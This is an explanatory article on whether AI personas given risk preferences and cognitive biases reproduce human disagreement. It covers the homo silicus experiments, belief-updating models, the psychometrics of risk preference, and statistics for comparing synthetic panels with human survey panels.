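# Can AI personas with assigned risk preferences and biases reproduce human disagreement?

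## Language models as stand-ins for people

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues a given passage. Since about 2022, economists, political scientists and psychologists have used these models as substitutes for human subjects. They put a description of a person, called a persona, before a question, record the model's answer, and repeat this with other personas. The answers from many personas, treated as a sample of people, form a synthetic panel. Such panels are cheap and fast, and their average answers are often sensible, but it is much less clear whether answers within a panel differ from one another as human answers do.

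### How a model answers, and why it can answer differently twice

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking i is

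p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "rise" an 80% chance and "fall" 20%. At temperature 0.5 the chances become about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top-scoring token. Mistral, a French AI company, illustrates this by asking its small model Mistral 7B to name the best mythical creature in one word. At temperature 0 the answer is always "Dragon". At 0.2 the token "Un" becomes possible, probably as the start of "Unicorn".

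In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to servers processing many users' requests in batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which shifts the tokens' scores slightly and occasionally gives a different token the highest score.

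All this run-to-run variation is sampling noise unrelated to the persona, so it has to be measured separately to find out how much personas differ. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this by asking 1,000 personas 15 questions three times each, in 45,000 separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, keeping each persona's text the same across repeats.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tried to increase disagreement in a panel by raising the temperature of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model given persona prompts. The variance of the answers rose but stayed too low even at high settings, and more of the answers were invalid. Developers are also losing the option to change the temperature. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells them to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and reasoning cannot be switched off in two of its current models, GPT-6 Astra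 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. A study run at temperature zero therefore cannot be repeated at the same setting on these models.

A persona prompt might read as follows (the example is invented):

> You are a bond trader with twelve years of experience. You dislike risk and will give up some expected profit to avoid a large loss. You tend to anchor your estimates to the first number you see. The two-year yield is 3.9%. What will it be in three months? Answer with one number.

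The second sentence assigns a risk preference, meaning how much expected gain someone will give up to avoid uncertainty. The third assigns a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from some standard of rational judgement. Both are ordinary text in the passage the model continues, and they shift the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A researcher can write a hundred variants in an afternoon by making edits such as replacing "dislike" with "enjoy" or removing the anchoring.

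### *Homo silicus*

Economists have long assumed a rational agent, *Homo economicus*, given it preferences, a budget and some information, and deduced what it would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the MIT economist John Horton proposed a companion, *homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher equips in the same way and then runs instead of solving equations. He called language models implicit computational models of humans. Developers design them to respond as a person would, and their training text contains many examples of people working out what to buy, how to bargain and whether to take a job.

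Critics worried that a model's answers are a kind of weighted average of everything it was trained on. Horton replied that models are closer to random number generators than to estimators. A model trained on millions of reports of random draws between 0 and 1 should return any number in that range about equally often, while an averaging machine would answer 0.5. If opinions worked the same way, the model would already contain the range of human disagreement, and a researcher would only have to sample from it.

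The experiments in the same paper suggest the opposite. Horton ran them on GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models since withdrawn, so the results are now of historical interest, but later work copied the design. The main experiment used six games from a 2002 paper by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. In a typical game, "Left" gives the other player 400 and the chooser 600, while "Right" gives the other player 700 and the chooser 300. Horton told some agents that they cared only about fairness between players, some that they cared only about the total payoff, and some that they cared only about their own payoff. The last group was given no preference.

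The most capable GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, followed its instructions almost exactly. Its efficient agents always chose the larger total, and its self-interested agents chose the larger sum for themselves. Its fairness agents chose the smaller gap between players, except in one game where the equal option gave both players nothing instead of a combined 1,000. Agents with no instruction behaved like the efficient ones. The weaker GPT-3 models nearly always picked "Left", regardless of the prompt.

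Charness and Rabin's human subjects split in five of the six games. In one, 31% chose 400 for each player over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player. Without instructions, the model showed no such split. Horton wrote that human variation of this kind "does not exist in LLMs unless they are endowed with differences." Recall of the published results does not explain the model's choices. When asked what share of people had chosen "Left" in four of the games, it answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%.

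In the original price-gouging experiment, published in 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people how fair it was for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% called it unfair or very unfair. Horton varied the new price from $16 to $100 and gave the agents political views from socialist to libertarian. Only the moderate and libertarian agents accepted $20, and none accepted $40. Oddly, the conservative agents were stricter than the moderates and judged every increase unfair.

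For the third experiment, Horton borrowed a budget question from William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, whose 1988 paper named status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Horton gave each of 100 agents a random belief about car and highway safety and asked it to divide a safety budget between the two under five framings. With neutral wording, most chose an even split and none chose 60–40. When the prompt presented 60–40 as the existing policy, it became the most common answer. The agents had not been assigned this bias. It came from the model, which matters for any study that gives a bias to some personas and withholds it from others.

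### The 2026 revision

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reran these experiments on newer models and added others in a revision that kept the old title, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Most of the models named in the revision date from 2023 and 2024, so these results too come from models that have since been superseded.

Horton and colleagues repeated the shovel experiment on GPT-4, collecting 100 answers at temperature 1 for each of 24 combinations of political view and price. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, leaving no disagreement within the group. The political label alone accounted for 80% of the variation in ratings. The gap between labels persisted when the researchers changed the product and the setting, and even when they asked GPT-4 to write versions designed to break the pattern. It was weaker in ten other languages, where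 liberals were slightly more tolerant of price rises than moderates. In the 2023 results, conservatives were stricter than moderates, but on GPT-4 they were more lenient by 0.3 points on a four-point scale, so the same label can make a persona stricter on one model and more lenient on another.

All five models tested showed status quo bias, but its strength varied widely. By the paper's estimates, presenting an option as existing policy multiplied the odds of choosing it over any alternative by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o.

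The sharing games brought the most important addition. Without instructions, Llama-3-70B tended to be selfish while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek favoured efficiency, and none of them resembled the human subjects. So Horton and colleagues built a mixture. Write v_E, v_I and v_S for the lists of how often the efficient, inequity-averse and self-interested agents chose "Left" in each of the six games, and v_CR for the human list. The researchers then looked for weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that minimise

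‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_CR‖².

For GPT-4o, the mix was 37% efficient, 10% inequity-averse and 53% self-interested agents. For the other three models, the inequity-averse share was zero. 100 agents drawn in these proportions then played a different set of Charness and Rabin's games, with two stages and two decision-makers. Their mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents without personas.

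That is a real improvement on games that weren't used to fit the weights, but the typical miss is still roughly 31 percentage points, down from 43. The variety also came from outside the model, since the human data determined how many agents of each type to create. Each agent remained a nearly pure type, and a mix of pure types can match the share of people who choose "Left" even if no agent weighs fairness against money as a person might.

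A new experiment on gambles comes closer to assigning biases. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, with the reverse pattern for losses. The economist Ryan Oprea found the same pattern in a task without any risk. Participants valued a set of 100 boxes, some with money inside, knowing that they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is a guaranteed sum. Horton and colleagues gave both versions of the task to five models and varied the persona's skill at arithmetic. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Haiku 3 made pronounced human-like errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek mostly gave the mathematically correct value, and showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt said "you are very bad at math". Horton and colleagues think these models have learned how people with weaker arithmetic go wrong, but add that only human data can settle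 the dispute over Oprea's finding. If better models err less by default, people who build synthetic panels will have to decide how much human error to add through the prompt.

The revision also reran a 2023 hiring experiment across 43 models. Imposing a $15 minimum wage led the simulated employers to choose more experienced dishwashers, much as a minimum wage had led real employers to choose more productive workers in Horton's own field experiment. The shift was about one month of experience when the prompt omitted the usual wage for the job, and about three months when the prompt included it. The revision suggests that the model fills in details missing from the prompt, and may fill them in differently as other details change.

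They make fairly modest claims for the method. Simulation lets a researcher pilot an experiment, test the wording of questions, estimate how many subjects a study will need and look for hypotheses worth testing on real people. They compare it to economic theory more than to data collection. Conclusions about humans still need human data, though statistical methods can use simulated answers to supplement an existing human sample. They expect simulation to work best when a clear instruction can describe the mechanism, the subject is well covered in digital text, and human results exist for a related task. Horton discloses a role as economic adviser to Anthropic, whose models appear in the experiments, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the simulation code and the documentation for the accompanying software. The code is public, which makes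 the results easy to check.

### Ways to build a persona

Horton assigns traits to each agent with a sentence stating what the agent wants, believes or does badly. This method is appealing because it lets the researcher control exactly what differs between two agents.

Much survey research uses demographic facts instead. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a minimal prompt that lists only sex, age, education and income. Horton and colleagues are sceptical of such prompts. They argue that telling a model to answer as a 30-year-old man works only if the model accurately captures how age and sex affect the answer, and that otherwise it may produce a caricature. Human data also give reason for doubt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier, who found that facts such as gender, age and education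 explain only a small share of the variation in how people label texts, so people who match on these facts still differ a great deal. By contrast, a political label explained 80% of the variation among GPT-4's shovel buyers, though the tasks are not comparable.

Some studies try to restore the missing detail with free-text biographies. The study of security attitudes also uses a model to expand the same four facts into a description of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies, a family and a most memorable experience. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform, uses longer life histories, which a model generates in response to questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study. The model then answers demographic questions in the character of each history, and the platform selects a set of histories whose ages, races and party loyalties match a target population. These personas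 are more detailed, but a model invented the detail, so a biography of a 60-year-old with a low income also includes whatever the model tends to associate with such people.

Building personas from real people's answers avoids that problem. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) uses 522 people's replies to 65 survey questions. The model receives each person's replies either as questions and answers or as a life story that GPT-4o wrote from them. A persona tested against the same person's other answers is called a digital twin, though *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also uses the term for personas made from demographic attributes alone. Real individuals may not be necessary when only the group matters. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes work by Huang and colleagues, who gave models personality questionnaires completed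 by real participants, and then artificial ones generated from published averages, spreads and correlations. The two sets of questionnaires produced very similar results.

The instruction given to the model can also vary. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares telling a model to immerse itself in a respondent's persona with telling it to predict that respondent's most likely answer. Its main findings on accuracy held under both. The choice could still matter for a study of disagreement, because a panel of most likely answers may leave out people who would answer unexpectedly.

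All four kinds of persona can change what a model says, but that alone doesn't make a population of agents differ as people do. Someone still has to decide how many traders dislike risk, how strongly each one anchors, and how much two traders with the same description should differ. In the sharing games, the proportions came from human data. A group that nobody has surveyed is harder to simulate because the model would have to get the differences right without such data.

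## Why people with the same information disagree

For personas to differ as people do, their descriptions have to include whatever makes people differ. Economists often start from a simple rule for how someone changes their mind:

new belief = prior + k × (signal − prior).

The prior is what the person believed before the news, and the signal is the news itself, expressed as a number. The weight k, normally between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance from the prior to the signal that the person moves. Someone with k = 0 ignores the news, and someone with k = 1 replaces the prior with the signal.

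Suppose one forecaster expects inflation of 2% and another expects 4%. Both read a report that points to 3%, and both use k = 0.5. Their new forecasts are 2.5% and 3.5%. They trust the report equally but still disagree because they started with different forecasts.

Two forecasters who start with the same prior can disagree after reading the same report. If both have a prior of 2% and the report points to 4%, the forecaster with k = 0.2 moves to 2.4% and the one with k = 0.8 moves to 3.6%.

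If people differ only in their priors, shared news shrinks the gap between them to (1 − k) times its old size. If they differ only in k, the gap after the news equals the difference in k multiplied by the surprise, so it is zero in quiet times and large after a shock. A panel of personas could therefore have about the right spread on an ordinary day and the wrong one in a crisis.

For a person who reasons by the laws of probability, k depends on how uncertain the prior and the signal are. If the prior and the signal's error are both normally distributed, k = V / (V + σ²), where V is the variance of the prior and σ² is the variance of the signal's error. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5.

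### Where biases enter the rule

Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, write anchoring as anchor + α × (true value − anchor), with α below 1. This is the updating rule with an arbitrary number in place of the prior. Anchoring everyone to the same number makes a panel agree more. For example, if two bond traders who would forecast yields of 3% and 5% on their own are both shown today's yield of 3.9%, an α of 0.5 moves their forecasts to 3.45% and 4.45%, which are half as far apart.

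Overconfidence changes k. In Yee and Sharma's version, an overconfident person treats the variance of the signal's error as σ²/κ, with κ above 1. If V and σ² are equal, a κ of 4 raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. When everyone sees the same public report, this overconfidence makes people with different priors converge faster. It pushes them apart if each has a private signal, or if only some of them are overconfident. Overconfidence in one's prior lowers k instead, because it shrinks V. So the instruction "you are overconfident" doesn't specify what the person is overconfident about, or by how much.

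Under confirmation bias, k is higher for reports that support a forecaster's existing view. Suppose the forecasters with priors of 2% and 4% read a report of 1% and then a report of 5%. Each uses k = 0.5 for the report that supports their view and k = 0.1 for the other. They finish at 1.85% and 4.35%, further apart than they began. If they had used k = 0.5 for both reports, they would have finished at 3.25% and 3.75%.

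Someone with recency bias keeps k, the weight on the latest observation, too high as evidence builds up. With a constant k of 0.5, the latest observation gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. To weigh all observations equally, a person would have to lower k with each new one. Extrapolation is a similar bias, in which a person forecasts the next return as r̄ + θ × (r − r̄), where r̄ is the average return and r is the latest one. Someone with a positive θ expects an above-average return after a good year, even if returns are unpredictable.

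### Risk preference changes choices, not beliefs

Risk aversion appears nowhere in these formulas. In standard theory a person forms a belief and then decides what to do about it, and risk preference matters only for the decision. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, use a simple version of a 1969 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the share of wealth that an investor puts into stocks is

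(expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance).

Suppose two investors both expect stocks to earn an excess return of 4% a year, meaning 4% more than a safe asset, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). The investor with a risk aversion of 2 holds 0.04 / (2 × 0.04) = 0.5, or half their wealth, in stocks. The investor with a risk aversion of 5 holds 0.2, or a fifth. Their portfolios are very different, but a survey of their forecasts would find no disagreement.

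The same formula shows why it is hard to infer investors' beliefs from their portfolios. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 who expects only 1.6% holds 20% of their portfolio in stocks, the same as the more risk-averse investor who expects 4%.

In standard theory, a risk-averse bond trader should take a smaller position than a bold one with the same information, but give the same forecast. If a study assigns different levels of risk aversion to simulated traders and their forecasts differ, the model has linked caution to a particular view of interest rates, and the researcher has to explain why.

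One reason people with the same information report different forecasts is that some may lose more from errors in one direction. For example, a pension manager may lose three times as much from each point of inflation underestimated as from each point overestimated. If losses are proportional to the size of the error, this manager should report the 75th percentile of their beliefs. For a bell-shaped belief centred on 3% with a standard deviation of one point, that is about 3.7%. A forecaster with the same beliefs who minimises the expected squared error, as Patton and Timmermann (2010) assume in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, would report the mean, 3%. Surveys usually record only the reported number, so they can't show whether the underlying beliefs differ. Patton and Timmermann cite earlier work by Capistrán and Timmermann, who found that differences in such losses can explain some of the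 dispersion in US inflation forecasts.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, can have a similar effect. In one common model, an ambiguity-averse person acts on the worst odds they consider plausible. An investor who thinks the excess return on stocks could be between 1% and 7% would invest as if it were 1%, and might give a figure close to 1% when asked for a forecast.

Market interest rates are a trickier case because they already include a reward for risk. A two-year yield of 3.9% might combine an expected average short-term rate of 3.5% with a premium of 0.4 points. Anyone forecasting the yield has to forecast the premium too, and the premium depends on how much risk investors in that market will tolerate. This is the market's risk aversion, not the forecaster's, so two traders have no reason to make different forecasts merely because one is more cautious. But a trader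 who reports the yield at which they would buy, rather than a forecast, will add a personal premium.

The last explanation is that caution and pessimism may go together in real people. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used US household surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through low stock returns reported less willingness to take financial risk, were less likely to own stocks, and were more pessimistic about future returns. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2012), Malmendier and Nagel acknowledge that the earlier data could not show whether people avoided stocks because of their beliefs or because their tastes had changed. Either way, a panel in which cautious personas are somewhat more pessimistic could be realistic, even if risk aversion does not cause pessimism. To judge whether it is, a researcher would need to know how strong the link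 is among people.

Real investors also act on their beliefs much less than Merton's formula implies. Giglio and colleagues found that investors who expected stock returns to be one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. With a risk aversion of 4, the formula predicts 6.25 points. Correcting for measurement error raised the estimate to about 1.2 points. The estimate was about 3.6 points, though imprecise, among investors who traded often, checked their accounts often and were extremely confident. Personas that always took the position the formula prescribes could have realistic beliefs and still react to them far more strongly than real investors do.

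### What drives disagreement among people

Giglio and colleagues' data come from clients of Vanguard, a large US asset manager, who answered a short survey every two months. The 21 waves from February 2017 to June 2020 produced 46,419 responses, and the average respondent held more than half a million dollars at the firm. Because many people answered repeatedly, the researchers could separate changes over time from lasting differences between individuals.

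The lasting differences between respondents were much larger. Among people who answered at least five times, the date of the survey explained 5% of the variation in expected one-year stock returns, while the identity of the respondent explained 47.5%. The rest came from individuals changing their minds and from measurement error. Average expected returns fell by more than four percentage points after the crash of March 2020, but this was small compared with the gap between optimists and pessimists. A separate survey by RAND, a research organisation, with 61 waves from 2008 to 2016, found much the same result.

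Demographics explained very little of this. Giglio and colleagues tried to predict who was persistently optimistic from age, gender, wealth, region, confidence, past returns and how often people logged in. Together, these characteristics explained 2% to 7% of the lasting differences, depending on the question. The upper figure is only about 3% of all the variation in expected stock returns. That is a serious problem for personas that consist of an age, a sex and an income, at least on the subject of the stock market.

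"Identity of the respondent" labels a pattern without explaining it. A persistent optimist might have an unusual prior, an unusual way of reading news, or a habit of answering surveys with high numbers. Giglio and colleagues suspect a complicated mix of characteristics and experiences, some of which economists have yet to identify.

Malmendier and Nagel's inflation paper tests one possible explanation for disagreement, that people have lived through different inflation. They used 57 years of answers to the Michigan Survey of Consumers, a US household survey, and grouped respondents by year of birth. In their model, people continually re-estimate the average level of inflation and how long its swings last. The weight on each new quarter of data is about 3.04 divided by the person's age in quarters. The weight is 0.025 at age 30 and 0.013 at age 60, so a surprise moves the younger person's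 estimates about twice as far.

When two people's experiences of inflation differed by one percentage point, their forecasts for the next year differed by 0.67 points on average. In the high-inflation years of the 1970s and early 1980s, the gap between people under 40 and people over 60 widened to almost three points, with the young expecting more inflation. The gap had faded by the 1990s. News that affected everyone equally cannot account for it, because the comparison was between age groups within the same quarter. Differences in what older people buy did not explain it either. Experiments also support the idea that memories matter. In *Lifetime Memories of Inflation*, showing people past episodes of falling inflation strongly reduced their inflation expectations.

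This is consistent with the Vanguard survey, in which age and past returns explained very little of the disagreement. Malmendier and Nagel explain differences between the average 30-year-old and the average 60-year-old, but most disagreement is among people of the same age. Giving each persona a birth year could therefore help a panel reproduce the generation gap of 1980 and still leave its 30-year-olds far too alike.

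Professional forecasters are a useful comparison because they follow the same statistics. Patton and Timmermann studied monthly forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, from a panel that averaged 26 forecasters. They compared forecasts of the same year made at different horizons, up to 24 months ahead. Private news about today's economy is little help in predicting growth two years from now, since they estimate that less than a third of a current signal carries over that far. If forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different information, they should almost agree at long horizons and disagree more at short ones.

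Forecasters instead disagreed more at longer horizons. The standard deviation of their growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points at 24 months, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. Their relative positions also tended to persist. At horizons of more than a year, those in the most optimistic third for growth had a 66% chance of being there again the following year, compared with 33% by chance. Patton and Timmermann fitted a model in which each forecaster combines a fixed personal prior with a forecast based on data, and gives the prior more weight when the data are less reliable. They concluded that differences in forecasters' priors or models matter more than differences in information. They could not separate the effects of priors and models, so a persistent optimist might hold a different view of the economy's normal growth rate or might just have estimated it from different years.

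Forecasters disagreed more about growth when growth was low. In *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009) estimated that disagreement about output, unemployment and similar variables rose by about 40% during recessions. Patton and Timmermann explain the increase by suggesting that forecasters rely more on their priors in recessions. In the first example above, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the two forecasters 1.6 points apart instead of 1. By contrast, the generation gap over inflation widened because young and old people gave different weights to the same surprise. A synthetic panel might reproduce one of these patterns and miss the other.

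### Is risk preference a stable trait?

A persona prompt usually treats risk preference as a fixed property of a person. If it were, different ways of measuring it should roughly agree. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a day-long session. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks. Others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries, mostly with real money at stake.

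The average correlation was 0.06 between the self-reports and the tasks, and 0.08 among the tasks themselves. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for two measures of the same thing. Yee and Sharma cite a correlation of about 0.3 between self-reported risk aversion and choices with money at stake, which is still weak.

The case for a stable trait is still good. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from the answers, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from many tests. When 109 participants returned six months later, their factor scores correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. The factor also included some reported behaviour, such as smoking. But it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks, so the stable part seems to be mainly how people describe themselves and some of their habits.

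*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a far larger dataset of 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. It estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so noise in the tasks seems to explain little of the disagreement. The tasks may depend on other things, such as skill with numbers, or the situation may affect people's choices more than their general willingness to take risks does.

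This makes "you dislike risk" an odd instruction to test, because it resembles a self-report, and people's self-reports barely predict their choices between lotteries. A persona that described itself as cautious and chose cautiously in every task would be following its prompt well, but it would be much more consistent than a typical person.

These sources offer less evidence on biases. Yee and Sharma cite a correlation of about 0.5 between repeated survey measures of overconfidence, and note that the same person may be more averse to losses in one domain, such as money, than in another, such as health. Confidence looks steadier. In the Vanguard survey, the respondent's identity explained 61% of the variation in how confident people felt about their stock-market answers. But confidence isn't the same as overconfidence, and a person can be sure of their views on stocks and quite unsure about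 inflation.

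## How a synthetic panel is compared with a human one

Suppose five people forecast inflation of 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.0%. Five personas, each representing one of them, forecast 1.90%, 1.95%, 2.00%, 2.05% and 2.10%. Both groups average 2%, and the personas rank in the same order as the people they represent. But the human forecasts span 2 percentage points, while the personas' span only 0.2. The researcher's choice of statistic therefore determines whether the panel looks successful.

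The table compares it with two other invented panels. The reversed panel has the same five forecasts as the human panel but assigns them to the wrong personas, so the copy of the lowest forecaster forecasts 3% and the copy of the highest forecasts 1%. In the identical panel, every persona forecasts 2%.

| | Narrow panel | Reversed panel | Identical panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 0 |
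| Disagreement ratio | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.54 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with the matched person | 1 | −1 | undefined |
| Average error for the matched person | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A panel can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. The narrow panel, for example, ranks individuals perfectly but has only a tenth of the disagreement it should have.

### Averages, spreads and shapes

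The simplest test is to subtract the average human answer from the average persona answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) divide this difference by the standard deviation of the human answers so that questions with different scales can be compared. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 US adults answering the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. When the prompt contained only demographic facts, the simulated averages differed from the human averages by 0.31 human standard deviations on a typical question. A perfect score on this test would not be evidence of realistic disagreement, because a panel in which every persona gives the average human answer would also get one.

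The disagreement ratio divides the panel's standard deviation by the human one. In the example, that is 0.079 divided by 0.79, or 0.1. A researcher has to calculate it separately for each date, because pooling the dates counts changes in average opinion over time as disagreement. For *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) took 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025 in which chief financial officers rated their optimism about the US economy, and had GPT-5.4 answer as the same executives. Across all dates together, the standard deviation was 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for the executives, a ratio of 0.92. Within a single quarter, the ratio averaged 0.75. The pooled ratio was higher because the model's average optimism swung more from quarter to quarter than the executives' did.

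Small panels make the ratio imprecise. With 26 forecasters, the average size of Patton and Timmermann's panel, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 14% of its value if forecasts follow a bell curve, so a ratio of 0.9 in one quarter could easily be due to chance.

A synthetic panel can also have a ratio of 1 when its distribution has the wrong shape. A population split evenly between forecasts of 1.3% and 2.7% has about the same standard deviation as one spread evenly over the five human forecasts above, but nobody in it gives a forecast between those two values. The earth mover's distance measures this difference. It is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two panels of the same size, a researcher sorts each panel's answers from lowest to highest, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. The narrow panel's gaps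 are 0.9, 0.45, 0, 0.45 and 0.9, which average 0.54.

That number doesn't show what kind of error the panel made. A panel with the right spread whose forecasts were all 0.54 points too high would get the same score. The score also doesn't depend on who holds which view, so the reversed panel gets a perfect 0.

### Disagreement over time

To test whether personas disagree more at the same times as people, a researcher measures disagreement in both panels at each date and correlates the two series. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026) does this for simulated traders who forecast the rates on euro interest-rate swaps (contracts that exchange a fixed interest rate for a floating one). It uses the next day's swings in the actual rates in place of a human survey. The main statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dates from least to most disagreement.

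If human disagreement over three quarters is 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 points, and the personas' is 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, the disagreement ratio is 0.1 in every quarter but the correlation is perfect. A central bank may need only this correlation to judge which of two draft statements will cause more argument, but if it used the panel to estimate how much argument to expect, the estimate would be ten times too low. A panel could also have an average ratio of 1 but disagree most in the quarters when humans disagree least.

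A high correlation also doesn't establish that the personas caused it, because a model might give more scattered answers to any confusing text, whatever persona it is assigned. And since disagreement tends to persist from one quarter to the next, a hundred quarters provide fewer than a hundred independent tests.

### The right belief for the right person

If each persona represents a known individual, a researcher can correlate the two sets of answers. The correlation ignores scale, so the narrow panel scores 1. The average error accounts for scale, but it favors answers that vary little from person to person. In the table, giving everyone the same forecast gives an error of 0.6, barely worse than the narrow panel's 0.54 and half the reversed panel's error.

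A correlation of 1 is also an unreasonable target when the persona includes only some of what shapes a person's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey by 31 facts each, including their country, income and personal values. The personas' answers correlated with the respondents' own answers at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression on the same facts explained 19.2% of the variation in the human answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 (√0.192). Most of the gap between 0.28 and 1 therefore comes from what the facts leave out. The regression had one advantage over the personas, because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

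People's own inconsistency also limits how closely a synthetic panel can be expected to match them. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and other survey answers matched the original responses 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of the retest figure. Giving everyone the most common answer, which ignores differences between people, achieves 59.3%, or 75% of the retest figure. The detailed simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest figure, while simulations based on demographics, with 60.4% accuracy, closed about a twentieth.

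Repeated surveys allow a stricter test. Some executives are always more optimistic than others, and all of them may become gloomier in the same quarter. To account for this, Graham and colleagues removed each firm's average and each quarter's average, then compared what remained. After this adjustment, a model score one point higher was associated with an executive score 0.28 points higher, down from 0.57 before. The smaller figure better measures whether the model's scores rise when a particular executive is unusually optimistic.

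A model can predict individual answers well and still produce an unrealistic population. If 70% of people in every group agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 70% of the time but produces no disagreement.

### Links between beliefs, and reactions to news

A synthetic panel can match the human answers to each question separately and still combine those answers in unrealistic ways. Park and colleagues averaged the strength of the correlation between each pair of survey questions, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. The average was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for demographic simulations and 0.21 for the most detailed simulations. A demographic persona's answers are therefore much easier to predict from one another than a person's are. *Answering the persona, not the person* measures effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways in which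 answers vary. Across 15 questions, it found 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model.

Comparing the correlations pair by pair is more informative than these summaries. The average strength could be right even if the wrong questions were correlated, or if every correlation had the wrong sign. Random noise also weakens correlations, so a poor simulation can look realistic. Among Park and colleagues' simulations, those built from short self-descriptions had the weakest correlations between questions, but they were also the least accurate about individuals.

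The most demanding test compares how beliefs change. With answers from before and after a piece of news, a researcher can calculate each person's k, the weight on the news in the updating rule. The average k may match even if half the personas overreact and the rest ignore the news, so the spread of k and who has high or low values also matter. The personas also have to stay the same, because a model that generates them after it is given the news could create disagreement by making them more extreme. Collodel checks for this with a fixed panel, which the model generates before it is given the text.

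Synthetic and human panels can also be compared by their responses to experiments. Effect size is commonly measured as the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the most detailed simulations exaggerated human effects by a median factor of 4.9, though simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.92 across experiments. Too little spread in the simulated responses exaggerates effects, because the difference is divided by a smaller standard deviation. But these simulations had 87% of the human spread on survey questions, and the same shortfall in the experiments would explain a factor of only about 1.15.

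### Persona differences or sampling noise?

Suppose each persona answers the same question many times, the personas' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each persona's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances add, so a panel with one answer per persona has a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Only 10% of that variance comes from differences between personas, and the rest is sampling noise. If the human standard deviation were also 0.32, the disagreement ratio would still be 1, a perfect match.

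Averaging several answers from each persona reduces the noise. The reliability of an average of R answers is

G(R) = between / (between + within / R),

where "between" is the variance of the personas' long-run averages and "within" is the variance of repeated answers from the same persona. In the example G(1), also known as the intraclass correlation, is 0.1. It takes ten answers per persona to reach 0.53 and 27 to reach 0.75, which psychologists conventionally call excellent. Averaging also narrows the panel, here from 0.32 towards 0.1, so a disagreement ratio means little unless the study specifies how many answers it averaged.

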